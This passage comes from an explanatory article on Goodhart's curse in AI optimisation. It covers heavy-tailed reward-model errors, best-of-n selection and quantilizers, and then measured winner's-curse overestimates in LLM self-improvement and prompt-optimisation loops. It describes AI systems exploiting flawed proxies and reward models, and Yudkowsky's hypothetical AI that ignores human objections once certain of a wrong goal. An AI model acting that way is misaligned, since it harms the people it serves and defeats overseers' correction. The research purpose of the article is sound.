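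Heavy tails also weaken a standard safeguard. Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, a way of comparing two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, a new model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by rarely producing outputs with enormous scores, while the penalty stays close to zero. A penalty using Rényi divergence punishes large increases in an output's probability more severely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this penalty keeps the reward bounded for a broad class of tails, although a bounded reward can still be misleading.

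### When the error depends on the option

Selection can do worse than a random choice only if bad options are more likely than good ones to get inflated scores. This can happen even if every score is unbiased. Suppose 99% of options are ordinary, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the proxy scores them exactly. The other 1% are worth −100, and the proxy scores each of them either 200 too high or 200 too low, with equal probability.

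A random choice is worth 8.9 on average, and the top scorer out of 10 is worth 12.4. The top scorer out of 100 is worth −27, because there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is a harmful option that scores 100, which no ordinary option can reach. The top scorer out of 1,000 is worth −99. A chooser who knew how the errors worked would avoid any option scoring 100, but the raw scores alone don't show that these options are harmful.

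El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stronger selection on a proxy can drive the average true value of the selected options towards minus infinity. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but the worst options have the heaviest error tails.

Making a proxy more accurate for only some options can make selection worse. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If every option's score has independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, selecting for higher scores yields higher true values on average. But if the proxy perfectly measures options more than one standard deviation from average and leaves the mediocre ones as noisy as before, the gain from strong selection vanishes, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options with lucky errors.

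Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a small model of this kind for best-of-*n* selection, which means drawing *n* outputs from a language model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. There are only five possible outputs. The best has a true value of 0.9, a proxy score of 0.8, and a 16% chance of appearing on each draw. Two rarer outputs have inflated scores: one is worth 0.4 but scores 0.92 and appears 3.5% of the time, while the other is worth 0.1 but scores a perfect 1 and appears 0.5% of the time. Wahi's formula gives these averages:

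| Outputs drawn | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

With eight draws, the sample usually includes the best output but not the worst of the overrated ones. With more draws, selection increasingly picks overrated outputs. From 87 draws on, it does worse than taking the first output, and the true value of the selected output approaches 0.1 as the number of draws grows.

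The shape of the curve depends on where the scoring error lies. When Wahi moves the largest error to the most common output, which is worthless, selection deteriorates from the base as it increasingly favours that output. Overrating every output equally would do no harm, since the ranking would stay the same. The model's scoring also involves no luck, so an overrated output gets the same inflated score every time, and scoring it again would not reveal the problem.

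The behaviour of real reward models is less clear. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value. They also say that a better search might have uncovered heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2023 study might have had heavier-tailed errors than theirs. The models they tested are small by current standards, so the tail measurements are weak evidence about the reward models that leading developers use now.

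Tail thickness alone does not determine how selection affects true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur on options of low true value, and strong selection drives the true value to its minimum. The true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors suggest.

### Will a powerful optimiser find the harmful errors?

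Yudkowsky thinks so, and noise is not his only reason. People will make mistakes when they try to write down what they value, and an AI that searches more options will find smaller loopholes. One natural answer is a version of the Bayesian remedy, in which the AI treats its stated goal as an uncertain estimate of what people want and avoids options where the uncertainty is large. Yudkowsky replies that people would have to specify the uncertainty too, and that a powerful search would also exploit mistakes there.

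Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose designers define human values by a flawed rule about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it heeds people's objections because they are evidence about what brains want. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes from the rule that people most want heroin. It is now certain about its goal, so it no longer heeds objections. Yudkowsky also conceded that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He gave the jointly normal case as an example where choosing the highest proxy score is still the best strategy.

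In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are limited, and the objective never captures everything the developers intended. They argue that avoiding harm requires the resulting error to have a thinner tail than the true goal, which they consider unlikely when the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the error's tail or locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting model size.

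Not knowing how heavy the error's tail is seems a weak reason to treat harm as the default. The supporting theorems cover only particular families of distributions, an acknowledged limitation, and even a heavy tail only brings the result back to average when the error is independent of the true value. The proposed limit is also hard to assess if nobody can locate the breaking point, because nobody can then tell whether the limit falls before or after that point, or how much useful improvement it gives up.

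Both the reassuring theorems and the worrying ones assume independent noise, which is a poor model of the failures people fear most. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still fall for one that a cleverer system designed to persuade. That error isn't random, and we can learn little about it from the expert's record on ordinary proposals. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. In Garrabrant's terms, such cases are extremal or adversarial. They can occur without the 1984 effect, which isn't enough to predict them.

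A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a systematic error can matter more than noise. A recommendation algorithm is meant to satisfy a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' proxy is accurate about the user's original tastes but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate has a true score of 56,539, but the one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a true score of 986.

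In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect by human standards. They show that a test can exclude every disastrous proxy only by requiring the proxy to be right about every state. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings. An AI can agree with people about three of them and give its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The result proves that a disastrous proxy could pass a less strict test, but doesn't give the probability that training would produce one.

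This work gives some support to limiting optimisation. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the top one. In the example with the rare harmful options, picking at random from the top tenth is worth about 13 on average, compared with −99 for taking the top one of 1,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, but some proxy with much less information can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

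Deciding where to stop requires evidence of true value from outside the proxy. Wahi points out that performance can start to fall while the proxy score is still rising, so stopping only when the score levels off may be too late. Fresh test items scored by the same judge can show that a system has memorised the old items, but they can miss a flaw in the judge that affects old and new items alike.

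## Measured overestimates when AI systems select their own improvements

Developers can let a language model rewrite its own instruction, the text that tells it how to do a task, and keep each rewrite that scores better on a set of test items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of the improvement in those scores is real. They cite Harrison and March, and Smith and Winkler, for the effect they tested. Their test items have known correct answers, so the model can't raise its score by exploiting a flawed judge. The main source of error is luck in the choice of items, since an instruction can suit 16 particular questions better than it suits questions in general.

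### The loop and the held-out items

A run begins with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and repeats three steps 20 times:

1. The model reads its current instruction and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. A program scores the new versions on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and compares them with the current version's score on the same items.
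3. If the best new version beats the current one, it becomes the current version. Otherwise nothing changes.

The selection set stays the same throughout a run, as in most systems of this kind. To find the real gain, Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items not used for selection. A comparison of two instructions on 600 items has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. With 16 items, the standard error would be roughly 4 to 11 points, based on the disagreement rates they observed.

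Hu and Tang wrote down the design and five hypotheses of their main study before the first run. The study covers three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did all three, and a 7-billion version did TREC, which makes four settings. In each setting, they ran every combination of selection rule and selection-set size eight times with different random seeds. They took the four wrong answers shown to the model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

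### How large the overestimates were

The table gives averages for the plain loop described above, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and "real gain" is its held-out accuracy minus the starting instruction's.

| Setting | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
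| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction in error was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On TREC, runs with 256 items also found instructions that were 6 to 10 points better. On the other two tasks, the larger set made the score more accurate without clearly improving the instruction.

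There was no convincing sign that the search left the model worse off than before. In three exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 items, accuracy ended an average of 5.4 points below where it started, but that loss was not statistically significant. In the eight new runs, the average loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

Hu and Tang also compared the size of the overestimates with a prediction. The prediction assumes that the true effects of the proposed changes have standard deviation τ, and that the errors in measuring them are independent, with standard deviation σ. The highest measured gain among four changes then exceeds that change's true gain by 1.03σ²/√(τ²+σ²) on average. If all the changes are equally good, τ is zero and this becomes the 1.03σ that Smith and Winkler found for four equal options.

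The loop accepts a change only if it scores above the current version, which makes the overstatement larger. A single change that is truly 6 points worse, measured with σ = 6, passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is about 9 points too high on average.

Hu and Tang's predictions account for this, and for the error that all four rewrites share because the program compares them with the same current score. They took the distribution of true effects from separate pilot runs. With 16 items, the average overstatement for changes accepted in the first generation was 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 items, it was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8.

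Although the predicted and measured overstatements match closely overall at 16 items, they differ widely in some individual settings. On Banking77 the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and on TREC with the smaller model it was 1.9 against 5.9. Each of these figures is an average over only four to six changes, and Hu and Tang did this analysis after seeing the main results. The predictions therefore seem to be about the right size in general, but they aren't accurate enough to correct the score on a particular task.

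### Prompt optimizers

The same problem appeared in GEPA, a published tool in which one model improves another's instruction by studying its failures. The newer Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions. After 1,000 evaluations with a 16-item selection set, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

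With 256 items, measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but the instructions were no better. One reason is that scoring each candidate on fewer items leaves more of the budget for new candidates. The runs with 16 items tried about ten times as many rewrites. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so these overestimates don't cast doubt on their published gains.

A second tool, MIPROv2, gives a cleaner test of whether a small set leads to the wrong choice, because it chose from nearly the same list of instructions at both set sizes. On TREC, it gained 11.4 real points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. The better instructions were available in both cases, but noise in the small set kept the tool from choosing them.

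Most developers start from something better than a one-sentence instruction, so Hu and Tang ran the loop again with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that one of its own earlier runs had produced. With 16 items, the measured gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points over eight runs, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points (standard error 2.7). On Banking77 the measured gain was 11.7 points and the real gain was 0.2, which suggests that nearly all of the measured gain can be luck when little real improvement is left to find.

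### When no change is the best option

Besides picking the best-scoring rewrite, the loop has to determine whether to replace the current version. Ranking the rewrites only compares them with each other, so if most changes are harmful, even the best-scoring one may be worse than no change.

Most changes after the first generation were harmful. In extra runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

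Rasmusen's threshold for adopting a new policy applies here too. Let *t* now stand for the true effect of a change, *x* for its measured gain and *m* for the average true effect of proposed changes. Keeping the current version has an effect of zero, so the threshold becomes

*x* > −*m*σ²/τ².

Suppose *m* = −2, τ = 2 and σ = 6. The threshold is then 2 × 36/4 = 18 points. After shrinkage, only a tenth of the distance between *m* and the measured gain remains, so when the measured gain is 18, the expected true effect is −2 + 0.1 × 20 = 0.

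With these numbers and independent errors, the change with the highest measured gain out of four has an average measured gain of 4.5 points and an average true effect of about −1.4 points. The plain loop would accept a change in about 85% of generations. A selection set 16 times larger would cut σ to 1.5 points and the threshold to 1.1 points.

In the worst case, all proposed changes are equally harmful and τ is zero, so a high score is never a reason to accept one. Hu and Tang prove that if the program draws a fresh selection set each generation, the plain loop gets steadily worse even though every accepted change shows a gain. Trying more rewrites per generation speeds up the decline, because ordinary noise is then more likely to give one of them a high score.

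### Why stricter rules did not help

Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules in their main study:

- **Significance test:** accept a change only if it beats the current version at the 5% level.
- **Select, then confirm:** choose the best rewrite on half of the selection set, and accept it only if it also wins on the other half.
- **Bayesian rule:** accept a change only if its expected true effect is positive, using *m* and τ from pilot runs.

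None of them beat the plain loop over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below it on average (95% interval for the difference: −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. The significance test rejected so many good changes that it lost 7 to 12 points on TREC.

The Bayesian rule did work in a separate test of single decisions, each with fresh items. With 16 items, the plain rule lost 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. Reusing the selection set may explain the difference. A version that won partly by luck on those 16 items keeps its lucky score as long as the items stay the same. In the later generations, the current version's score was inflated by about 14 points on average, so a rewrite without similar luck would have to be more than 14 points better to replace it.

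Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It would make the plain loop stricter than it looks, so adding a threshold could block real improvements. With 16 items, changes made after the first accepted one overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. This suggests lock-in but doesn't prove it was the cause, and rewrites of the same text may share some of the current version's luck.

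Drawing new items every generation is not a simple fix. When Hu and Tang tried it on TREC with 64 items, the loop accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 real points instead of 21.3. The comparison had only three runs per condition.

When the selection set is reused, a Bayesian correction needs more than the shrinkage formula. The formula assumes that errors average zero before the choice, but this is no longer true once the current version has won on the same items. Comparing this generation's rewrites can't reveal an error they all share. A full calculation would also have to model every earlier score, and it would still need a good prior. On GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the Bayesian rule ended 5.7 points below the plain loop.

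Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule called REUSE for this situation. REUSE tells the model proposing changes only which change the program accepted, if any, and shows it no scores. It also divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions, so later changes need stronger evidence. By contrast, Zayx Shawn's *PACE* (2026) limits the chance of a mistake in each decision but not over a whole run.

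Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest land, with a language model proposing changes over 200 rounds. Under the other rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement, while REUSE accepted no such changes. Yet the bad changes evidently did little lasting harm, since with 2,000 selection items, accuracy rose by 7.02 points under REUSE and by 7.04 when the program simply kept the best scorer.

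### Checking the gain on fresh items

Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the choice. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items the loop had never used for selection. For runs with 16 selection items, computing the gain from these scores removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses to score rewrites.

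An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain in those runs was 6.2. Doubling the check to 128 items reduces the error to 4.4, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. A shrinkage correction can also be computed from scores the loop already has. That correction removed most of the average bias but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

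Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate method, SIREN, for use after a search has ended. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search didn't use, and splits the pool in half ten times. In each split, it uses one half to give every candidate a weight based on its score, and the other half to measure the weighted average accuracy. SIREN reports the mean over the ten splits, with a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

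In tests with 11 models on maths and law questions, the winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference was the value of SIREN's own weighted mixture, which weights the candidates nearly equally, giving a candidate with 10 points more accuracy only about 11% more weight. Much of the gap is therefore the difference between the best candidate and a typical one.

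When Xu and colleagues compared each method with the result of its own selection rule, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. This comparison treats the observed scores as the true ones, so it doesn't measure any luck in the top score. In their simulation of 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, where the true values were known, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. For a developer who plans to use one winning instruction, testing it on fresh items is a more direct way to estimate its performance than using SIREN.

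*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. In 60% of them, the result was tested on tasks not used in selection. Only 22% reran the whole loop two or more times and checked each rerun separately. Without those checks, it is hard to tell a lucky run from a reliable method.

### How far the results extend

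Hu and Tang's models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and changed only instructions. Hu and Tang did not test coding or agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and this extra noise would increase the overestimate, other things being equal. Better models might propose fewer harmful changes, which would lower the threshold for accepting a change. However, the stronger proposers that Hu and Tang tried still proposed mostly harmful changes after the first generation.

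*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) provides some evidence from an experiment that tested changes to the software around a fixed language model that solves Python problems. With 48 validation tasks for each decision, only two changes passed the strict test, and both also met the target for improvement on separate audit tasks. A substantial share of all the proposed changes met that target too, so the test avoided false gains but rejected many changes that looked useful.
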